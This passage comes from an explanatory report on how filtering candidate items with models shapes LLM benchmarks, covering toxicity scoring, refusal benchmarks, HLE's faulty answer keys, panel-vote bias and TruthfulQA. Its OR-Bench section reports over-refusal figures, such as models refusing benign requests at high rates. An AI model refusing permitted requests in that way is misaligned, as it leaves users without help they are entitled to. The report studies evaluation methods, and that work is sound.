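The rescoring also changed how models compared. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had stored the responses of 37 models to some of these prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them, the share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models with the least toxic responses hardly moved, so the old ranking was more reliable at the top than further down.

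Researchers who score new responses but keep the old prompt labels make a different mistake. About 10,000 of the old "toxic" prompts are no longer toxic by the newer standard, so models seem to handle toxic prompts better than they actually do. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring everything again for each comparison and recording the date.

This will be possible only until December 31, 2026, when the service shuts down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These preserve many of the old labels, but nobody can use them to grade a new model's responses.

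Hartmann and colleagues also describe two limits that affect the tool's use as a filter. The API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the official documentation didn't mention, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. Jigsaw also calibrated the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.5 means at best that the text is equally typical of toxic and non-toxic comments. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, a comment with that score has only a 2% chance of being toxic. A benchmark builder who treats 0.5 as an even chance will discard many harmless comments.

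### When the filter resembles the model under test

If a filter also supplies the answer key, the benchmark is partly circular. The filter's mistakes count as correct answers, so a model that is more accurate than the filter loses points wherever the two disagree. The problem is worse if the filter is one of the tested models or similar to one.

Suppose the team in the invented example tests one of its own three moderators, and this model refuses exactly the requests it flags. It would refuse 10% of the plain requests and 40% of the alarming ones, or 25% of the whole pool. But the benchmark contains only requests that all three moderators approved, so the model refuses none of them. A rival with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the moderators', also refuses 25% of the pool, but it refuses 17% of the benchmark. If the team selects requests by majority vote instead of unanimous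 approval, the moderator refuses 14% of the benchmark and the rival refuses 22%, so the moderator's advantage is smaller but still there.

Real models may not refuse the requests they flag. Cui and colleagues argue that a model's ability to judge requests is distinct from its tendency to refuse them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of their moderators, refused 88% of a hard subset of OR-Bench, so being a moderator didn't guarantee it a good score. But this subset contains only requests that several large models had refused, and Gemini was in that group, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it refuses requests in general.

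The choice of moderators may affect the results of the models that builders leave out more. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a moderator because it flagged too many requests. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on 56% of requests and with Gemini on 53%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each of them on more than 80%. On the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of requests and Llama 3 70B refused 2.2%. If Claude had been a moderator, the benchmark would probably have contained fewer of the requests that Claude refuses.

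Cui and colleagues cite Claude's strictness as a judge to support their claim that its high refusal rate is genuine. This is weak evidence, because they measured that strictness by comparing Claude with the other moderators. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5, which is better evidence because it too indicates a high refusal rate for Claude 3.

This circularity can extend to a model's training. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers on the Perspective API and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on text that the API rated as non-toxic, then tested the model with the same API. For non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 48% to 23%.

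GPT-2 may have become less toxic. But its API score also improves if the API wrongly marks statements by gay men as toxic, because filtering then removes those statements from the training text and the model produces fewer of them. Separating the two effects requires a second measure, such as human ratings.

### The case for filtering

Builders have good reasons to filter automatically. If three people each spent one minute on every one of OR-Bench's roughly 100,000 candidates, the work would take 5,000 hours in total. Gehman and colleagues scored at least 80 gigabytes of text, far more than people could read.

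Human labels aren't always better, either. In the test of 100 requests, the three paid workers were right 71% to 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the moderators. The workers thought a question about "controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" was illegal, although day trading would be a harmless answer. The comparison somewhat favours the moderators because their joint verdict was one of the five votes that determined the correct labels, but the gap is large.

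Pozzobon and colleagues point out that reading toxic text can also cause lasting psychological harm. A filter that removes the worst material protects the people who check the rest.

The law is another reason to filter automatically. Hartmann and colleagues describe how a 2017 German law required online platforms to remove clearly illegal content, which pushed them towards automated tools and encouraged research on them. That law didn't apply to benchmark builders, but they have legal limits of their own. In many countries, for example, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, so a team that collects web data has to remove any such images before anyone reviews the collection.

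These reasons justify removing text automatically, but not treating every rejected text as unsuitable. Checking a sample of the rejected texts takes little work. In the invented example, the strict vote with independent errors rejects 1,055 harmless requests, of which 784 have alarming words. A random sample of 100 would contain about 74 with alarming words, and one person could read it in an hour or two. If the rejected material is illegal or too disturbing to read, the builders can still publish their rules and how many texts each one removed.

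## Keeping only the questions that models fail

A *difficulty filter* gives each candidate question to one or more models, compares their answers with the answer key, and keeps the questions the models get wrong. These models are the *filter panel*.

Builders use difficulty filters partly because older tests have become too easy. If every model solves the same 950 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, only the other 50 can show which model is better. Filters also save expert time, which is scarce. Models can try thousands of questions cheaply, so builders use them to remove the easy ones and ask experts to read only the rest.

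The rules for dropping questions vary in strictness. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) lists several from recent benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, dropped any question that more than four of eight models solved. MMMU-Pro, whose questions come with images, dropped any that at least three of four models solved from the text alone, so its filter also removed questions that don't need the image.

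KMMMU uses a stricter rule. It consists of Korean exam questions with images, taken from civil service tests, technical qualifications and academic Olympiads. The team collected about 68,000 questions, and five annotators checked them against the original exam papers. The team then ran four models in sequence, starting with Phi-3.5-Vision and ending with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and removed every question that any of them answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about one in 20. A harder subset, KMMMU-Adv, contains the 627 questions that three further models also failed.

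A filter that removes any question a model answers correctly will also remove some hard questions because of lucky guesses. If four models know nothing about a question with four options and guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The filter would therefore remove about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions that are beyond all four models. These are *false rejections*, sound candidates that a filter removed. Questions with open answers are much harder to guess, so their share of the benchmark would grow.

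Lee and colleagues checked whether their filter had changed the mix of questions by comparing embeddings of the question texts before and after filtering. They found little difference, which is evidence that the questions still cover similar topics. But the comparison can't show whether a larger share of them have wrong answer keys, because a wrong key doesn't change the question's text.

### Why wrong answer keys survive

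If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as having failed, so the filter keeps the question as if it were hard.

Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidates, of which 5% have a wrong key. The panel fails 20% of the 9,500 sound questions, which leaves 1,900. It also "fails" 95% of the 500 wrongly keyed ones, which leaves 475. The benchmark then has 2,375 questions, and 20% of them are faulty. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

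faulty share after filtering = e · w / (e · w + (1 − e) · s)

Here e is the share of candidate questions with a wrong answer key, w is the share of those that the panel fails, and s is the share of sound questions that it fails. Stronger models make the problem worse because they reduce s but not w. If the panel fails only 5% of the sound questions, 475 sound and 475 faulty questions remain, so half of the benchmark has wrong answer keys.

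Most builders have people review the survivors. Suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the faulty questions and never reject a sound one.

| | Panel fails 20% of sound questions | Panel fails 5% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of the candidates | 5% | 5% |
| Faulty share after the filter | 20% | 50% |
| Faulty share after the review | 7% | 23% |
| Share of faults a review must catch to get back to 5% | 79% | 95% |

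Even after a fairly careful review, the benchmark has a higher share of wrong keys than the unfiltered candidates had.

Reviewing the candidates before filtering wouldn't change these results if the reviewers caught the same share of faults. The filter multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound questions by w / s, the review multiplies it by 0.3, and the order doesn't matter. Reviewing first means reading 10,000 questions instead of 2,375. But reviewers may well catch fewer faults after filtering, because a question that no model can answer is often slow for a person to check.

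The KMMMU team checked its questions before filtering them, but with such a strict filter, the check has to be extremely accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the 68,000 candidates still had a wrong answer key after the check, and that 90% of those passed the filter. They would make up 612 of the 3,466 remaining questions, or 18%. To keep that share below 5%, the check could miss a wrong key in no more than about one candidate in 350. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 52.4% on the 627 questions in KMMMU-Adv, so at most about half of those can actually have wrong keys, apart from any wrong keys the model matched by luck.

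### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-studied difficulty filter is the one used to build Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE, and nearly 1,000 academics and other experts wrote the questions.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written solution, and several leading models tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model succeeded, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

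Contributors could change a question and try again, so several attempts could be versions of the same question. The organisers encouraged changes, such as adding answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. People with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. The journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that there were 6,000 candidates between the two rounds. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a private set to detect models trained on the public ones.

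Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 1,100 hours, and reviewing all 70,000 attempts would have taken about 5,800. The filter saved a lot of expert time, but five minutes is seldom enough to check a research-level derivation.

The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Every contributor with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors got nothing for a question that the models could answer.

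In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The audit found that 29% of the questions (± 3.7 points) had answers that peer-reviewed research directly contradicts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse used human experts and its own software. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

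One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of the Earth's matter in 2002. The stored answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is "noble", and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives for producing trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them, since contributors had to defeat the models but reviewers didn't have to confirm the answers. The Bayes calculation applies even without bad incentives, because a filter also concentrates honest mistakes. Bad incentives would add to the effect by raising the share of faulty candidates. For example, a contributor who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may stop at a wording that no longer has a clear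 answer. The audits can't separate the two explanations, because nobody audited the questions that the models had answered correctly.

The organisers responded with reviews of their own. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. For the whole public set, they report 15.4%. They consider such rates normal for expert-level benchmarks and point out that doctors often disagree about complex cases. Some of the flagged answers may be right, but a question on which specialists disagree is still a poor one for a test that marks a single answer as correct.

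### Repairing the questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 questions without changes. For 1,143 others, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and the internal reviewers chose between or combined them. The paper labels the remaining 689 "uncertain".

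Some questions outside the 668 may also have been sound. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain group includes questions that the team lacked the expertise to settle. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science.

One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asked what share of tokens is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations. The answer key now gives the theoretical value, exactly 1.

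Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points overall for most models, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose text or answer key had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, these figures imply that the team changed the text or answer key of about a quarter of the text-only questions.

The repaired questions were easier than the rest for at least two of the models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and only about 24% on the rest, as inferred from the published results. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 are 52% and about 40%, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both sets. The gaps for the first two models are what one would expect if many of the repaired questions had passed the filter because of faulty answer keys rather than difficulty.

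The gap may have other causes. The unrepaired questions include the uncertain ones, and any wrong answer keys among them lower the scores. Models also helped find doubtful questions and propose repairs, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

### Physicists check the failures

Two groups of physicists have examined HLE's physics questions more closely. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 99 of these questions to study how well models detect errors in reasoning. Each question was text-only, had an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. For 16 of them, the stored answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers later dropped 11 questions from their study, some because they had more than one defensible answer. One of these asked about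 metal fatigue and required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The stored answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate. Faculty and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, audited questions from six physics benchmarks in their own subfields. For HLE, they started with 202 text-only questions and examined 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grading software in four, and the model in eight.

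Selecting the questions that a strong model always fails is a way of filtering for difficulty. It produced a set in which 88% of the questions were faulty, although those 86 faulty questions were only 43% of the original 202.

After the team excluded the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise comes from dropping questions that the model had mostly failed. If it had scored zero on all of them, dropping them would have raised its score to 82.3%. The evidence that the questions were faulty is the physicists' judgement of each one, not the higher score. The physicists had the model's responses as well as the answer keys, which may have made some keys look more doubtful. They also didn't examine the questions that the model had passed, so any wrong key that it happened to match is still in the benchmark.

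Faulty questions also hide differences between models, because all models tend to fail them. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.6-Sol by 6 points before the audit and by 14 on the 116 questions that remained after it. But faults don't always affect models equally, and the choice of panel can put some models at a disadvantage.

The published figures on HLE's faults cover different questions and count different things:

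| Source | Questions covered | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | text-only chemistry and biology | published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | subset on biology, chemistry and health | experts disagree with the answer | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Phan and colleagues | public set | experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
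| Zhai and colleagues | text-only, all subjects | the team changed the question or key | about 26% (implied) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions with several steps | the answer is wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 text-only physics questions | wrong key, ambiguity or missing assumption, among questions the model failed | 43% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two physics figures. Yeadon and colleagues counted only bad answers, while Ansari and colleagues also counted questions that left out an assumption needed to find the intended answer.

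None of these audits has a control group of unfiltered HLE questions, but the other physics benchmarks offer a rough comparison. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 13% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, far below HLE's 43%. But HLE's questions were new as well as filtered. CMT-Benchmark, another collection of new questions by experts, had faults in 30 of 50. Research-level questions may simply be hard to write without mistakes, so HLE's faults can't all be attributed to the filter. OpenAI's audits have also found defects in coding benchmarks.

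Grading errors also lowered physics scores. In PHYBench, they caused 40 of the 56 failures that the physicists examined. For one problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P / (3√6) and the key was (√6 / 18)P. These are equal, but the grading software marked the answer wrong.

On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems, and its score after the audit was 87.5% on 54. The official solutions aren't public, so the physicists derived their own. Against these solutions, the model scored 82.6% on 56 problems before anyone repaired the wording. Most of the difference therefore comes from how the answers were evaluated rather than from badly worded problems.

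### Scores that rise without progress

A difficulty filter also makes models look as if they have improved. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it fails some questions by chance. The filter keeps those questions, and the model will get some of them right the next time. This is *regression to the mean*. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, the next result tends to be less extreme.

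Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 200 half of the time. A filter that keeps only the questions the model fails in one run will keep the 200 it never solves and about 100 of the others. The model's score on these 300 questions in that run is zero, because the filter removed every question it solved. On the next run, it will solve about 50 of them and score about 17%, even though the model has not changed.

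HLE shows the effect on a smaller scale. When the organisers later ran the panel's models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those could contribute up to 5 points. The organisers chose not to filter more aggressively, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A new model that scores 8% on HLE may be no better than o1 was during filtering.

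The best-known measurement of this kind of bias comes from image recognition. Researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Models scored about 12 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to models having adapted too closely to the original test. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that much of the drop came from how the photographs were selected.

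The builders had tried to match the new photographs to the old ones by how often people agreed with the label. They estimated this for each photograph from a small number of people, so some unclear photographs got high ratings by luck and entered the test as clear ones. Models did worse on these photographs. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This selection used people's ratings instead of models' failures and lowered scores instead of raising them, but in both cases the error came from chance in the measurements used for selection.

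Builders can reduce regression to the mean by requiring a model to fail each question several times. In the example with 1,000 candidates, requiring two failures instead of one leaves 250 questions and lowers the model's next score from 17% to 10%. But repeated runs don't remove questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that knows the right answer fails them every time. If the pool also contained 30 such questions, they would make up 9% of the benchmark after one run (30 of 330) and 13% after many (30 of 230). A simpler way to account for regression to the mean is to run the panel again on the finished benchmark and use those scores, not zero, as the baseline for later models.

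## How the choice of filtering models affects model comparisons

Running the panel again gives later models a sensible baseline, but it doesn't make comparisons between panel members and other models fair. A difficulty filter removes questions that its panel solves, so each member tends to lose questions it would have got right. A model outside the panel may lose fewer of the questions it would have got right. Model A could therefore score above or below model B on questions drawn from the same pool, depending on which of the two the builders used as a filter.

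### Filtering against a single model

Early evidence comes from AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to remove cues from a set of commonsense problems. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on embeddings from one model, called the *adversary*. Each classifier trains on a random part of the dataset and predicts the correct answers to the remaining items. AFLite removes the items whose answers the classifiers predict most reliably, then repeats the process until few predictable items are left.

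In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to the inference dataset SNLI with three different adversaries. The table gives the accuracy of three models, in percent.

| Adversary | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| ESIM+GloVe | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| BERT | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

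The three models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full dataset, by 9.6 after filtering with BERT, and by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. These figures don't isolate the effect of filtering the test set, because Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data too. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with RoBERTa, so the remaining items were harder or more disputable for people too.

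Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered only the test items of two inference datasets and two sets of commonsense questions. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%) after filtering with the strongest adversary.

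The models ranked differently depending on the adversary. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a few items can change the order of models that all score close to chance. On the commonsense questions, where most scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Stronger adversaries also left in more of the inference items that human annotators had disagreed on, so the rankings depended more on disputed labels.

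When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, almost all models fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because noise alone should have moved some of the mid-ranked models up. The tested copy and the adversary had separate further training, so the disadvantage came from the pretrained model they shared.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to write items that a particular model would get wrong. That model was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds, and it scored well below chance on the items from those rounds, while most other models scored around chance.

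### Why a vote can't raise a member's score

Newer benchmarks usually filter questions with a panel of models rather than a single model. Li proves that, under a threshold rule, a member's own vote cannot raise its score on the questions that remain. Suppose a four-model panel consists of B, C, D and either A or E. It keeps a question if fewer than half of its members solve it, which means at most one.

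| Question | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | E | Kept if A votes | Kept if E votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | right | right | yes | yes |
| 2 | none | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 3 | one | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | one | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | two | right | right | no | no |

The fourth vote matters only for questions 3 and 4, each of which is solved by exactly one of the other members. If A votes, question 3 stays because A fails it, and question 4 is removed because A solves it. A then scores one out of three and E two out of three. If E votes instead, the scores are reversed, although both models solve three of the five original questions.

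The same reasoning works for any panel and any threshold. Giving A's seat to another model can only remove questions that A failed and add questions that A solved. Let e be the number of questions kept only when A votes, l the number kept only when the other model votes, n the total kept when A votes, and s A's score when the other model votes. The loss from voting is then

loss = (e · s + l · (1 − s)) / n

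In the example, this is (1 · 2/3 + 1 · 1/3) / 3, or one third. The loss can be zero but never negative. KMMMU's stricter rule removes a question if it gets a single right answer, so every panel member scores zero on the answers it voted with.

This proof requires that the same answers be used to filter the questions and to score the models. If A takes the test again, it may solve questions it failed before, so whether it still loses has to be tested.

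### How much panel members lose

Li measured the loss using stored results from two benchmarks, without rerunning any models. The first, BigCodeBench, is a set of 1,140 programming tasks. One criterion for including a task in its harder subset, BigCodeBench-Hard, is that fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. The second, MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Li applied MMLU-Pro's majority rule to these questions.

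For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and replaced a member with an outside model. To separate the effect of the member's own vote from the effect of changing the panel, Li also replaced a different member with the same outside model and compared the results.

| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Points a member loses |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
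| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 |

With eight models on the panel, the loss is large enough to reverse many close comparisons. Doubling the panel roughly halved the loss on BigCodeBench but reduced it less on MMLU. Having relatives on the panel added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to a member's loss on MMLU at the panel sizes Li tested, and a larger panel did little to reduce this effect.

Some of the loss also carried over to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter plain-language instruction. When panels of eight voted with their answers to the first format, members lost 4.05 points on that format and 1.24 on the other. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, 31% to 34% of the loss carried over, whichever format was used for voting. Using new answers may therefore reduce a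 member's disadvantage without removing it. However, the two formats use the same tasks, and Li didn't measure a second run with the same prompt.

Models can be at a disadvantage even if they don't vote. Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one model line, such as Qwen or Mistral, with panels that had only one member from that line. The line's other models, which never voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks kept by the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. The effect was statistically clear for six of the seven lines. For Qwen, the only line large enough for a panel of 16, the effect was no longer statistically clear with the larger panel.

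This effect is much smaller than the drop of several places in the ranking in the experiments by Phang and colleagues. Their filters depended on a single model and often left scores close to chance, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Li describes the panel studies as exploratory. They cover only two benchmarks, use one stored run per model and format, and rely on model names to identify model lines. The panels were also drawn at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs, often from models that are cheap or available. The proof applies to any panel, but the loss may be much larger or smaller for a panel of closely related models.

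### Whether the order of models changes

A lower score matters most if it ranks a model below one it would otherwise beat. Li compared the order of models on several released subsets with their order on the full benchmarks. Any small subset will change the order of some models with close scores by chance, so the last column gives the range for random subsets of the same size. For MMLU, the random subsets also had the same mix of subjects.

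| Subset | How the builders chose it | Pairs of models | Pairs that changed order | Range for random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | rule about scope | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | human review | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | panel results and other criteria | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro | panel, then human review | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
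| The same, only models scoring at least 30% | panel, then human review | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Li counts a reversal as established only if both leads are statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs. None of the changes in the table meets this standard. The two SWE-bench subsets provide little evidence about the effect of filtering panels, because their builders didn't select tasks by whether models solved them.

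BigCodeBench-Hard is a more relevant test, but it has only 148 tasks, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about eight points in either direction. Real reversals could easily go undetected. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) used this subset because models do so well on the easier tasks that the hard ones should separate them better. Li's count provides no evidence that the hard tasks reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of these 153 models better than randomly drawn tasks would.

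Only the MMLU questions clearly depart from chance. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of eight small models to remove 5,886 questions: four versions of Llama 2, two of Yi, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Experts then reviewed the rest, and the team added new questions and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. Li studied the original four-option MMLU questions that remained after this process.

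Most of the changes in order were among weak models. Of the 70 systems unrelated to the panel, 31 scored below 40% on the full set of MMLU questions and between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order on the kept questions means little. Among systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, the number of changes was within the range for random subsets, although Li chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

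Li established 36 reversals after adding 79 systems that other developers had built from the panel's models. In each, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose line held half of the panel's votes. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this. Descendants of Llama-2-7b changed order with unrelated systems in 315 of 770 pairs, compared with 34 to 44 in random subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and answer key. But the panel's votes aren't public and the human review also removed questions, so Li can't attribute the difference to the panel alone.

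Filtering also affected the panel members unequally. Five of the eight have stored runs, and relative to their scores on all questions, these five did an average of 1.68 points worse on the kept questions than similar systems. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. The filter used different runs of these models, so a gain doesn't contradict the proof. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have extra options, the average loss was 1.57 points, but about one in seven same-sized groups of other systems lost at least as much.

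This does not imply that MMLU-Pro is unfair to strong models from families outside the filtering panel. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about one point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro, and neither model was on the panel. Filtering with weak models can therefore help separate strong ones, though the added questions and answer options probably account for some of the wider gap.

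### TruthfulQA and the size of models

Filtering can also affect a conclusion about safety. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The paper's best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful, which suggested that making models bigger could make this problem worse.

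The team first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on GPT-3 with 175 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they added to the benchmark without testing them on GPT-3.

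Lin and colleagues published average truth scores for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the filtered averages can be calculated from those two. The table gives these averages on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-Neo/J is a similar family of models with different training data.

| Model | Parameters | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 28.8 | 37.8 |
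| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 23.8 | 28.7 |

From the smallest to the largest model, scores on the unfiltered questions fell by about 9 points for GPT-3 and 10 for GPT-Neo/J, so the decline doesn't depend entirely on the filter. Scores on the filtered questions fell by about 14 and 15 points, roughly one and a half times as much, which makes the overall decline look larger.

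The effect of GPT-3's last increase in size, from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, does depend on the filter. Its score fell by 7 points on the filtered questions but rose by nearly 3 on the unfiltered ones, though that rise could be due to chance. The 175-billion model scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. No other model had a gap above 9 points, and with five other prompts the same model's gap was between 2 and 8. This is consistent with Li's finding that only part of a filter model's loss carries over to a different prompt.

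The unfiltered questions aren't a perfect control, because their writers had already learned what GPT-3 gets wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, such as asking what mops can be used for instead of broomsticks. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. When they paraphrased the original questions, the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the decline, although the choice of topics might contribute.

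The scoring rule also affects the comparison. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" and irrelevant remarks get credit. Small models gave more uninformative answers. The smallest GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative 14% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest, so the larger model was no worse by this measure.

Later models didn't continue the decline. Lin and colleagues report in an update to their paper that the largest models in three newer families did better again on a multiple-choice version of the test. The improvement was slow, and most of these models had extra training to be helpful or honest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found similar recoveries on six of eleven other tasks where larger models had at first done worse.

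*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared TruthfulQA scores for 63 models from 16 families, most of them without such extra training. In most families, scores fell with size among small models and rose with size among larger ones. The turning point ranged from about 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Families trained on carefully selected data, such as Phi, showed no decline at any size tested. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-3's scores stop falling after 6.7 billion parameters, which fits the pattern in most families better than its scores on the filtered questions do. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so contamination may account for some of the rise among larger models.

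## Requiring tasks that run and can be graded by tests

Programming benchmarks exclude most candidate tasks before any difficulty filter could apply, because the code doesn't install or tests can't verify whether a solution works.

The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), in which models fix problems in real software. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store the code and history of their projects in *repositories*. Users report a bug or ask for a feature in an *issue*. A programmer then proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers *merge* it if they accept it. Many pull requests also add tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

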